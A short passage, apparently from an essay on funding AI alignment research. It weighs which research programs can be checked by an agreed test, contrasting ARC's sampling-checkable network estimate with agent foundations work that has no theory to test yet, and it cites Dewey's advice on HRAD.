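Both camps also have to accept the test in advance. ARC's attempt to estimate the accuracy of its 432-parameter network might qualify, since anyone can check the answer by sampling. Alex Altair's work on agent foundations can't offer a similar test yet because, by his own account, he has no theory to check. A funder's best option there may be to follow Dewey's recommendation for HRAD and pay for enough work to find out whether the research is more important than it looks.
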